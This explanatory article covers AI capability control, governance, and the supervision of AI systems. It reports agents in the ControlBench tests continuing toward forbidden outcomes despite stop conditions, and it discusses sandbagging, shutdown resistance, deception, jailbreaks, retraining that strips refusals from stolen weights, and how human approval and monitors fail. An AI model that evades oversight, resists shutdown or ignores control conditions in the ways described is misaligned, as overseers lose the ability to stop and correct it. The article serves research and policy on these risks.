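# AI capability control in governance: limits, supervision and standards

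## What does AI capability control mean?

AI capability control means limiting what an artificial intelligence system can do. The usual alternative is to leave the system's abilities alone and train it to use them well, for instance by teaching a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a crime. Capability control developed as an idea in philosophical writing about how people could stay in charge of machines far more intelligent than themselves. Governments and AI companies have since applied it to existing systems, mostly under other names.

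A capability is something a system can do when it or its user tries, whether or not it normally does it. A propensity is how the system tends to use its capabilities. A chatbot that could write working malware but nearly always declines has the capability but a low propensity to use it. Risk depends on both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people lose control of a system only if it has both the capabilities that make this possible and a propensity to use them against human intentions, though a person with bad or merely eccentric motives could direct it to use them that way.

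A safeguard is any measure that reduces the chance or the harm of misuse or malfunction. This includes every capability limit adopted for safety, but many safeguards are not capability limits. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The models that fit this definition change as newer ones are released, which makes rules about frontier models awkward to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would use a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) to decide which models count, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

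### Bostrom's division

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term. The ninth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what he calls the control problem, which he approaches through economics. A summary of the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of someone who hires an agent to find a house. The client cannot tell how many houses the agent really viewed, and the agent, who will not live there, has reason to cut corners. The backers of an AI project have the same problem with their engineers. The engineers have a stranger version of it with the machine they build, and Bostrom thinks they must solve it before the machine becomes superintelligent, because the machine may be impossible to constrain afterwards.

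Bostrom sorts the possible solutions into two groups. Capability control limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants to do. *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) reprints his short definitions of the methods in each group. Among the capability control methods, boxing confines the system so that it can affect the outside world only through an approved channel. Incentive methods use rewards and penalties to give the system reasons to cooperate. Stunting limits the system's mental abilities or its ability to affect its own internal processes. Tripwires are diagnostic tests, possibly hidden from the system, with a mechanism that shuts it down if they detect dangerous activity.

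Motivation selection has four methods too. Designers can write the system's goals or rules down directly, keep its ambitions small (Bostrom calls this domesticity), give it an indirect way to work out which values to follow, or start from a system whose motives are already decent and make it more intelligent. Kaindl and Ferdigg come from requirements engineering, the discipline of stating exactly what a system must and must not do. They judged that their field's existing methods would most likely be enough for capability control, and that motivation selection would be much harder. Their judgment is about writing the requirements down, which is a separate matter from whether a real system would meet them.

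Incentive methods blur the boundary between capability control and motivation selection. In Bostrom's most detailed example, the machine wants nothing except certain secret strings of numbers, which its keepers hand over one at a time. The first string gives it 99% of all the satisfaction it can ever have, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. At any moment, nearly everything the machine can still gain depends on the next string. If defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing that string and cooperating carries a risk below 1%, the machine cooperates, regardless of what it might gain from a long-term plot. This arrangement relies on what the machine wants and removes none of its abilities, so the IEET's summary notes an overlap with motivation selection.

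Stunting and tripwires have held up better as policy ideas. Stunting can mean giving the system slow hardware or little memory, or restricting its data so that it learns only peptide chemistry, for example. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which adopts Bostrom's scheme, uses the term only for running the AI on inferior hardware. With one of Bostrom's tripwires, developers regularly test the system's abilities and shut it down if it shows unexpected new skills, improves too fast, or comes close to a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that triggers a response. Much of the policy of the 2020s follows the same approach, usually with a milder response than shutdown.

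Bostrom's readers did not expect capability control to work for long against a superintelligence. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports general agreement that it is a temporary measure at best. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, adds a social reason to the technical ones: a developer who restrains a machine may see it overtaken by a less careful developer's unrestrained machine. This may be too pessimistic, according to the same notes, because a restrained system might still be useful enough to help people reach a safer position. A participant who wrote as a political scientist complained that the others kept saying "we", as if all the builders of AI were one party with one set of values. The complaint is hard to dispute, and if it is right, a limit on one laboratory does little to restrain the others.

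### How the usage spread

Later writers have used the phrase both more loosely and more strictly than Bostrom did. The entry *Capability control method* on EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, still uses it in his sense. It lists his methods and keeps his distinction between an AI's capabilities and its motivations.

A looser definition, now widely used, treats capability control as a branch of computer security, covering procedures that monitor an AI system and control its behaviour. The usual example is a kill switch. This definition blurs Bostrom's contrast with motivation selection, which also aims to control behaviour. Envisioning's *Capability control*, a glossary entry, is broader still and includes filters that block harmful output, caps on computing power, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a program can run without affecting anything else.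 The reasoning behind the broad usage is that a system that can do little will do little harm, even if its goals turn out to be slightly wrong.

Firms that sell security software deal with a more modest version of the problem, which is how to limit the permissions of AI agents. These agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own by operating other software. Akamai's *AI Governance Framework* advises companies to keep agents away from data and systems beyond their authorised scope, and to require a person's approval before an agent takes a high-impact action. These measures are effectively boxing, applied to office assistants.

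*Option control*, an essay on the safety of superintelligent agents, uses the term "capability control" in a strict sense. An agent's options depend on both its environment and its abilities, so changing either can remove an option. The essay calls the first approach "environmental control" and reserves "capability control" for changes to the agent's abilities. Under this definition, a sandbox does not count as capability control because it changes only the agent's environment. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses a related term, "capability restraint", for limiting the pace of AI development itself. The concerns it discusses include losing ground to authoritarian states.

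### Three kinds of limit

These uses are easier to tell apart by where the limit applies. It can apply to the model itself, to the model's access to the world and the world's access to the model, or to the development process.

A limit on the model keeps an ability out of the trained model. A maker of homework software for children might remove instructions for explosives from the model's training text. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of policy measures, recommends filtering high-risk data in this way. Developers can also try to remove an ability after training. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI* proposes this for models that government customers would run on equipment that the developer cannot monitor. The developer would first remove general-purpose abilities to select targets and profile people, using unlearning (training a model to lose something it has learned)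 and ablation (disabling the internal parts that carry it). Under the proposed standard, removal succeeds if restoring the ability would cost more than the ability is worth.

A limit on access restricts the tools, data, networks or users that a model can reach. For example, an assistant may be capable of writing and sending e-mail but have permission only to read its owner's calendar. Restricting a model to approved organisations is also a limit on access, because it leaves the model's abilities unchanged but reduces the number of people who can use them.

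A limit on development is a rule that nobody trains or uses a model beyond a stated level until certain conditions hold. *The AI regulator's toolbox* compares licences that would cover specific large training runs to the rules for clinical trials, which a company may not start without approval. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that all developers commit to common limits and stay below them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next small piece of text, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes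 relative to people.

Bostrom's list fits this scheme fairly well. Stunting a system by depriving it of data limits the model, boxing limits access, and the ability tripwire limits development once it stops a project from going further. Incentive methods fall outside the scheme because they leave every ability in place. Training a model to refuse also falls outside it, because that is behaviour control. Output filters are a borderline case because the model still produces the forbidden text, but the filter keeps it from the user.

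### When a limit becomes a matter of governance

Capability control is a form of governance when someone with authority limits what an AI system can do, there is a way to measure the limit, someone checks that developers comply, and breaches have consequences. A programmer who runs an agent in a sandbox also limits what it can do, but few people would call that governance. Limits often meet only some of these conditions.

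The United States provided several examples in 2026. In June, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to work out a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that while officials were drafting the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week gated rollout. The government published no criteria for the shutdown, the gated rollout or the choice of organisations that got access, and the White House then said it would keep the framework secret.

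These limits had authority behind them and real consequences, but no public measure. De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but she objects to the way it is done. She distinguishes governance, which has published thresholds, fixed timelines, legible outcomes and accountability, from discretion, which rests on relationships and often on politics. She answers the obvious objection, that national security requires secrecy, with the history of export controls on encryption. The government published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules and kept its assessment methods classified. That seems a good answer about thresholds, though an AI system's skill at hacking is much harder to express as a number than the length of a key.

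Voluntary agreements between the American government and the industry have a similar gap. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* points out that nobody has made clear which agency judges whether companies honour their commitments, or what counts as breaking them. Even so, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato is a libertarian think tank that distrusts regulators on principle, but people who want far stricter regulation have just as much reason to object to the gap, because a company cannot reliably keep within a limit that no one has stated.

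Hassabis's proposal comes closer to the full set, at least on paper. A standards body under federal oversight, modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves, would design the tests and run them with government agencies. Laboratories would hand over new models thirty days before release, though at first the government would only encourage them to take part. ITPro quotes him as saying that once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the American market. Company policies tend to be weakest on independent checking. Under *A red line and oversight framework for government AI*, for example, the reviewers would be seven senior employees who answer to the company's chief scientist.

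### Who uses the exact phrase

The phrase "capability control" is used in the research literature and in reference works that draw on it. No statute, technical standard or official policy is known to use the exact phrase, though one may well exist that does.

Official texts use their own terms. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices for developers, and defines it as a framework for managing risk as they make their models more capable. According to *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), the European Union's AI Act requires "human oversight" of systems for high-risk uses such as medical devices and education. The Act also uses "high-impact capabilities" to identify the most powerful general-purpose models. Technical standards use "controllability" for the property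 that lets a person or an outside system intervene in an AI system's operation. Company policies and proposals such as Pachocki's usually use the term "capability threshold".

Human oversight and controllability concern people's power to supervise a system and intervene, however capable it is. High-impact capabilities and capability thresholds mark a level at which further duties begin, which may or may not include stopping. "Scaling" presupposes that capabilities will grow. None of these terms means a cap, so a government can adopt all of them without limiting what any model can do. A reader who treats them as synonyms will overestimate how much capability control the law contains.

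The choice of words has legal effects. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and warns that courts in many countries read a statutory term in its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists mean by it. A term can also be clear when lawmakers adopt it but later stop serving its purpose. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could perform 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

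## How does limiting capabilities differ from controlling behaviour?

Behaviour control works only as long as the model keeps declining to do something it could do. Capability control is meant to work whatever the model chooses, because the model lacks the ability, or lacks the tool, data or user through which the ability could do harm. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the model does its best to give a user a forbidden result. If the user still cannot get it, a capability limit is preventing it; otherwise, the developer was relying on behaviour.

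The underlying contrast is between capability and propensity. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer "propensity" to "alignment" because it is more flexible and less loaded.

Capabilities and propensities need different mathematics. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a formula that psychologists use for exam results. The chance that a test-taker succeeds at a task is

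P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance rises around that difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. In this formula more ability never hurts. A system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little, so for propensities they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

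Here θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth most on average, at $15. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, so both do worse than a system in between. As u goes to infinity, the second formula becomes the first, so a capability is the special case with no upper limit.

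Developers try to make a model refuse requests often enough to avoid helping a poisoner, but not so often that it becomes useless to a pharmacist. Lowering a capability doesn't allow this balance, because it reduces the model's success at every task that needs the capability, whoever is asking.

### One request, four arrangements

A developer can prepare in four ways for a user who asks its chatbot to help produce a dangerous pathogen. It can keep the relevant material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. It can let the model learn the material and then train it to refuse. It can add a filter, a separate program that checks the model's answers and blocks dangerous ones. Or it can restrict access to vetted users, such as the staff of approved laboratories.

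Refusal training fails when a user finds a jailbreak, a way of wording the request that gets past the training. Someone may switch off the filter, by mistake or on purpose. Thieves may steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run a copy on their own machines. The table covers each arrangement on its own, without other safeguards.

| Arrangement | If refusal training fails | If the filter is switched off | If the weights are stolen |
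|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the material | Protection unchanged: the model has nothing to reveal | Protection unchanged | Some protection, until the thief trains the copy on the missing material |
| The model learned it but refuses | No protection | Protection unchanged: the model still refuses | Very little: brief retraining removes the refusals |
| A separate filter blocks the answer | Protection unchanged: the filter still blocks the answer | No protection | None: the thief runs the copy without the filter |
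| Only vetted users can reach the model | Outsiders still have no access; vetted users could get the answer anyway | The same | None: the thief does not need an account |

The last column is based on research into models with published weights, where every user has the same access as someone who stole them. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that anyone who holds the weights can leave out a safety filter, and that a few hundred steps of retraining can undo refusal training at negligible cost. Keeping material out of the training data has proved the hardest safeguard to reverse, although they reversed it in their own experiments with about $80 of computing. An attacker also has to find the missing material and know how to train a model on it, and those two difficulties probably provide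 much of the protection that remains after a theft.

The top row of the table depends on two assumptions, that the developer found all the relevant material and that nobody gives it back to the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is encouraging on the first. It reports that filtered models did no better than chance on some proxy questions for biological-threat knowledge, and kept their general knowledge. The second could fail if a model with a search tool looks the material up, or if a user pastes in a scientific article and asks for an explanation. In both cases the model would be using its general ability to read and reason, which the developer left in place.

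Developers can combine these arrangements, and the combination protects against ordinary users better than any one of them does. An outsider would need to get an account, find a jailbreak and get the answer past the filter. The combination adds much less protection against someone who steals the weights, because the thief avoids both the vetting and the filter, and the remaining refusals are easy to remove.

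### Does refusal training remove an ability or hide it?

To a user, a model that refuses and a model that never learned the material can look the same. Definitions of capability have to deal with this. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability ψ is present in a model M if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ,

which means that the model's average score m, over a range of questions q and prompts p, stays clearly above a baseline τ. The score must also survive small changes of wording. A model with good refusal training would fail this test on ordinary prompts, although it still holds the knowledge. The definition therefore comes with a second distinction. A latent capability is one that prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring out, and an absent capability is one that the model would need training to acquire.

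Under this definition, if a jailbreak can bring the answer out, refusal training only hid the ability. The case is harder when no known prompt works but a short period of retraining does. The ability then counts as absent, since restoring it took training. That seems wrong if a few hundred steps were enough, because so little training could hardly have taught the model virology from scratch and more likely switched off the refusals. A better test would compare how much training it takes to restore the ability with how much it takes to teach it to a similar model that never had it. If restoring it takes far less, the model had not lost the ability.

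European policy already assumes that refusals can hide abilities. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, sets out how developers who sign it will test their most powerful models. Where appropriate, testers get the versions with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version if one exists. They also get engineering support to find refusals that might make a capability look weaker than it is. Signatories must try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as the people who might misuse it would, and must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. These rules make sense if the aim is to learn what a skilled attacker, or someone who stole the model, could get from it. Good refusal training may still count in the developer's favour, but as a safeguard, which the Code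 has developers test separately, including against jailbreaks and retraining.

### Is a model with a filter one system or two?

The filter in the pathogen example raises a similar difficulty. The model can still write the dangerous answer, but the filter blocks it, so whether this limits a capability seems to depend on whether one counts the filter as part of the system.

The Code of Practice defines the boundary of a model in more than one way. Its glossary notes that one model may exist in many versions, with different tools and safeguards. When the Code deals with the risk from a model, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced version with few or no safeguards. When it compares one model with another, "model" means a single version. The two uses serve different purposes. A regulator has to examine the bare model to learn what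 a leak would release, and the product to learn what customers can get.

For most purposes, whether a filter limits a chatbot's capability or only controls its behaviour depends on whether the person of concern can separate the filter from the model. A customer who reaches the chatbot through a website cannot remove the filter, so for that customer the model and its filter are one system with a limited capability. A thief who steals the model, or an employee with the right permissions, can use it without the filter, so the filter does not limit what the model can do for them. A developer who claims that its product "cannot" give help with pathogens should therefore specify which people the claim covers.

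### Capabilities apart from guardrails

People who assess the risk of losing control of AI systems use the distinction to decide what to study. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies and rated how far each supports the concern. They divide the relevant properties of AI systems into capabilities, which could allow a system to behave in ways that make it uncontrollable, and propensities, which indicate whether it would use its capabilities that way.

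They focus on capabilities for two reasons. First, they want to know whether near-future models will have dangerous abilities. Whether strict guardrails could hold those abilities back is a separate question, because how well guardrails work depends on the model's propensities. Second, there is more research on capabilities to draw on, while research on propensities is still sparse.

The first reason is sound. If an assessment takes guardrails into account, a dangerous model with good guardrails can get the same result as a harmless model, and nobody learns what would happen if the guardrails failed. The second reason is one of convenience, but it describes the field accurately. To build tests for 28 propensities, Romero and colleagues had one AI model write questions, each suited to a particular range of a propensity, and had another model judge the range without seeing the intended answer.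 The second model named the exact range for only 30.5% of the questions, though it came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This exercise checked the questions and has not yet shown what any AI system tends to do.

Capabilities and tendencies are harder to separate in practice than in definitions, as Uuk and colleagues admit in a footnote. They call their list of eight properties capability-focused. Autonomous replication, a model's ability to make and maintain copies of itself, clearly fits that description. Self-preservation fits less clearly, because they define it as an attempt to resist being shut down, which sounds like a tendency. The Code of Practice lists power-seeking and harmful resistance to changed goals as propensities, and it lists deception as both an ability and a tendency. Its third list covers what it calls affordances, such as access to tools and the level of human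 oversight, along with other sources of risk. Limits on access mostly affect the items on this third list.

Deception shows why the double listing is useful. When a model deceives someone in an experiment, researchers learn that it can deceive and that it does so under those conditions, but when it does not, they cannot tell whether it lacked the ability or the inclination. Positive results are therefore stronger evidence about capability than negative results.

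In their review, Uuk and colleagues conclude that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". This describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. No study in the review showed convincingly that its results would carry over to real use. Only two studies covered autonomous replication, and they had conflicting results. The models reviewed date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what the newest systems can do, and the reviewers warn that assessments may lag behind the technology.

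### Alignment and controllability

Limiting a system's abilities is different from being able to stop and redirect it. An AI system is aligned with someone if it pursues the objectives that person intends. Uuk and colleagues argue that robust alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary. A perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but strong enough safety measures might also control an unaligned one. They add that nobody has settled whether such measures could be strong enough for a highly capable system.

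In *Position* (May 2026), Li, Feng and Sun argue that alignment is not sufficient. They are discussing models that are aligned on the whole, which is a much lower standard than perfect alignment, so their disagreement with the view that alignment is sufficient is smaller than it looks. They define controllability as a system's ability to remain reliably open to interruption, override, redirection and constraint while it is running. The system should also stay useful when nobody is giving it such orders.

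ControlBench is a set of 900 tasks for AI agents, with 150 in each of six categories of risk. Each task combines a goal with a safety or control condition, specifies something the agent must not complete, and includes a criterion for judging whether it went ahead. The main experiments used agents built on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model plan and use tools, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model. Without added safeguards, the agents continued towards the forbidden outcome in 63% of the tasks. Two kinds of added safeguard reduced this to 58% and 59%. When the task was to gather information about internal systems, the rate was 93% without added safeguards and at least 90% with them. Many agents acknowledged the restriction, added cautious wording and kept working towards the forbidden outcome.

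Li and colleagues built the tasks with jailbreaks and other adversarial prompts, so 63% is the failure rate under attack, and we can infer little from it about ordinary use. The small effect of the safeguards is more informative, at least for the model and safeguards tested.

Li and colleagues treat alignment and controllability as different properties. Alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability is whether people keep their authority over it when that default is inadequate, disputed or unsafe. They draw this distinction in reply to the objection that the model's failure to stop shows only incomplete alignment, and that a better-aligned model would have learned to respect safety rules and defer to oversight. They accept that stronger alignment is valuable and want both properties.

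The reply is right conceptually, since a car with a careful driver still needs brakes, but the experiment does not settle the matter. The agents received the control condition as part of a written task and failed when they did not act on it. Training can improve how well models follow written instructions, so a defender of the objection could accept all the results and still hold the objection. Answering that defender would require testing models with better and worse alignment to see whether the failures persist among the best-aligned models.

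Their proposal is more convincing than the experiment it is based on. They would place a control layer between the agent and its tools, and no tool call would take effect until the layer approved it. If an agent ignored an order to stop, its tools would stop working. In the terms used here, an order that works only if the model obeys it is behaviour control, and a layer that blocks the model's tool calls is a limit on access. Only the layer answers the objection, because it would also work on a badly aligned model. It is still a design, and they have not tested a full version.

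### Is refusal training a form of control?

Li and colleagues use a different scheme from the one here, classifying safety methods by whether they act inside or outside the model. They call training a model to behave well an "internal control mechanism" and group it with steering and unlearning because all three change the model. Filters, monitors and restrictions on agents are external mechanisms. Under this classification, refusal training is a form of control.

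Maiwald and colleagues also classify both refusal training and unlearning as ways of removing a capability after the main training. They group them for the practical reason that both come late in training and are easy for an attacker to undo. This grouping is probably more useful for someone choosing safeguards for a model whose weights will be public.

Both schemes group methods that aim to remove knowledge from a model with methods that leave it in place. A regulator who reads that a developer has "internal controls" against biological misuse therefore cannot tell which kind the developer uses. Sorting methods by what the protection relies on separates the two, at least by aim. Unlearning that only trains a model not to output knowledge it still contains is a form of behaviour control, and only testing can show whether a given attempt did more than that.

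### What each approach costs

Removing an ability also removes its legitimate uses. Knowledge that would help someone make a virus more dangerous overlaps with knowledge that helps vaccine designers anticipate how the virus will change. Maiwald and colleagues measured this loss in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), with and without viral proteins in the data.

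One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on a protein. Each model was scored by how closely its ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. On viral proteins, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest, while the score of the model trained without viral proteins rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, both scores rose by about 0.23. Filtering therefore removed nearly two-thirds of what virologists would have gained from a bigger model, with almost no effect on predictions for non-viral proteins.

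The losses were also unexpectedly uneven. At the largest model size, filtering lowered performance by 0.342 points on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 on the family that includes influenza. In a more basic test, predicting missing parts of a protein sequence, most of the damage was to proteins from viruses that infect people but are not on the researchers' list of pathogens of concern. The main reason seems to be that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so there was more performance to lose. A developer who filters out a subject cannot assume that the model will lose the most capability in the most dangerous areas.

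When a model's weights are public, a virology laboratory with the right sequences could restore the missing ability as easily as an attacker could, with a slight loss of skill on other proteins. Because the ability is so easy to restore, filtering is a weak safeguard, but it is also less of a burden on people with a good reason to want the ability. Customers who can use a model only through its developer's website cannot restore the ability themselves.

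Behaviour training keeps most of the useful knowledge that limiting capabilities would remove. A model that has learned virology can explain to a student how vaccines work and refuse to help with a weapon, and its developer can change which requests it refuses without training a new model from scratch. But the model still has the dangerous knowledge, so the protection lasts only as long as the training remains effective. Models also sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

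Filters can also block too much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their control layer could do this and interrupt people unnecessarily, and that someone would have to decide who has the authority to override it. Vetting keeps the full capability available to people who pass, but it may exclude a competent researcher who has no recognised employer.

Another method aims to avoid the choice between removing an ability and keeping it. Maiwald and colleagues describe training techniques that concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can remove before release. The developer can then offer the complete model to trusted users and the reduced one to everyone else. The public version gets the protection in the top row of the table, while vetted researchers keep full access. However, anyone who steals the complete model's weights gets the dangerous knowledge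 without having to retrain the model.

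## What does supervising an AI system involve?

People have to set the limits on an AI system and check that they hold. Rules and standards often call this work "human oversight" without specifying what the humans should do. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to be more precise by calling the work as a whole "supervision" and dividing it into control and oversight.

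### Control and oversight

Control and oversight differ in when their methods act and at what level. The level can be technical (a rule in the software), sociotechnical (the working procedures of the people around the system) or governance (policy and the decisions of those in charge). Control consists of technical and sociotechnical methods that act before or while the system operates, and it aims to prevent failures. Oversight consists of methods that act after the system has operated or at the level of governance. It aims to detect failures, repair the damage and give people reasons to avoid a repetition.

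If a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, a software rule that blocks refunds above $50 is control, and so is an employee who must approve each larger refund before the money leaves. An audit of last month's refunds is oversight. So is a decision by the managers that the agent should not handle gift cards, but that decision has no effect until someone removes the agent's access to the gift-card system. This illustrates Manheim and Homewood's claim that preventive oversight needs control, because people can find a problem before it does harm but need a control to stop it.

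Control in this sense is broader than capability control because it also includes refusal training, which developers do in advance. The shop's $50 rule is both a control and a limit on access.

Oversight is active when people look for problems themselves, and passive when they respond to an alarm, a complaint or a report. Active oversight can be preventive, as when testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), or remedial, as when an inspector pulls faulty goods off a production line. Passive oversight can also be remedial. For example, a bank that discovers a fraud can often reverse the payment. Other passive methods don't correct problems directly. Anticipatory oversight gives firms a reason to reduce risks in advance, for instance by requiring them to disclose accidents. Non-reactive oversight, such as a register of near misses, provides information that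 may prevent later failures.

The categories overlap slightly. Manheim and Homewood's text gives anomaly detection as an example of preventive oversight, but their table of methods lists it under review after the event. The inspector's role also depends on whether the inspector and the production line count as two systems, in which case the inspector provides oversight, or as one, in which case the inspector is part of that system's control. The same difficulty arose with a model and its filter. Manheim and Homewood let managers choose, provided they record which description they use and how the arrangement is supposed to work.

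### What each method needs

The table condenses their account of the conditions under which each method can work and the ways it usually fails.

| Method | When it acts | What it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical control, such as a sandbox or fixed rule | Set before operation | A fully specified environment and enough information about the system's state | The rule has gaps, or an attacker gets round it |
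| Human control, such as approving actions or shutting the system down | Before or during operation | Attention, training, good incentives and a system that people can interpret | Fatigue, boredom, loss of skill, slow detection |
| Red-teaming and audits | Before release | Expertise, time and precisely defined risks | Testers miss what they did not foresee, or test what is easy to test |
| Escalation to more senior people | During operation | Continuous monitoring and a clear definition of failure | The institution responds too slowly |
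| Management review of records and incidents | Afterwards | Reliable records, a strong safety culture and protection for whistle-blowers | Detection comes late, or internal pressure hides the cause |
| Regulation and liability | Afterwards | Rules established in advance and early outside knowledge of failures | Detection comes late and the harm is irreversible |

Technical control is the most demanding to achieve because engineers must know nearly everything about the system and the situations it will meet. They know this much about a fuel pump, so they can automate one that works too fast for any human to supervise. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a general-purpose agent with access to the internet. Oversight has a more basic requirement, that somebody can recognise a failure, so an auditor who cannot tell a wrong refund from a right one provides no oversight, even after reading every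 record.

A method can also stop working when people use a system differently. A self-driving car may rely on a passenger to take over in heavy rain. That arrangement fails when parents start using the car to send their children to school alone, even though the software is the same.

Manheim and Homewood would therefore have developers document each method: its timing, the risk it addresses, the human's part in it, the conditions it depends on, the ways it can fail and the plan for reviewing it. They also adapt a maturity model from Microsoft, with five levels:

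1. Teams do not define the risks or measure whether their controls work, and they publish nothing about them. Any controls at this level give false assurance.
2. Teams publicise safeguards based on a patchy view of the risks. They often claim wrongly that oversight deals with a risk, or that the risk is not yet serious.
3. Teams publicly and correctly match risks to supervision methods, but they do not monitor all the important risks.
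4. Teams combine risk analysis with suitable, documented safeguards, but only at some stages of development or without continuous monitoring.
5. Teams address all the appropriate risks, including those that similar systems have revealed. They publish their safeguards before even internal use and watch for new uses and unknown risks.

These levels grade how well a developer manages supervision, not how much harm the supervision prevents. A developer could run an exemplary process for a system that no known method can supervise. Manheim and Homewood accept that such systems may exist, so they make developers responsible for arguing that their methods are sufficient for the risk.

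### Why human approval often fails

The most familiar form of human control is the human in the loop, a person who must approve a system's decision before it takes effect. Manheim and Homewood think this can work if designers plan for it, but warn that it often gives an automated process only "a veneer of human oversight".

One problem in supervising an AI system is finding the time to review its output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double the number of finished code changes per engineer. By the end of the study, AI tools had written about 90% of the changes. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to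 review.

The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. As far as the researchers could tell, quality did not collapse, because the share of changes that engineers later had to reverse declined slightly. But reversals are a crude measure that misses hidden defects, and this was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools.

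Reviewers who look at each action may stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which normally asked users to approve its commands. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

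The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that it let through. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. However, Anthropic was defending its decision to replace manual approval as the default, and the testers were in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk. The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate, so an unusable classifier that blocked every command would score 100%.

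In ordinary use of the product, users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect taste more than concern about safety. Still, people seem to exercise judgment when they have a few large decisions to make, and to stop doing so when they have hundreds of small ones.

Reviewers may also understand too little of the work they review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set constraints in advance, planned tasks with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. When they found the agent's code hard to review, some treated successful tests as a guarantee that it was correct, although tests cover only the failures that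 someone thought to test for.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that approving work without understanding it is meaningless. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

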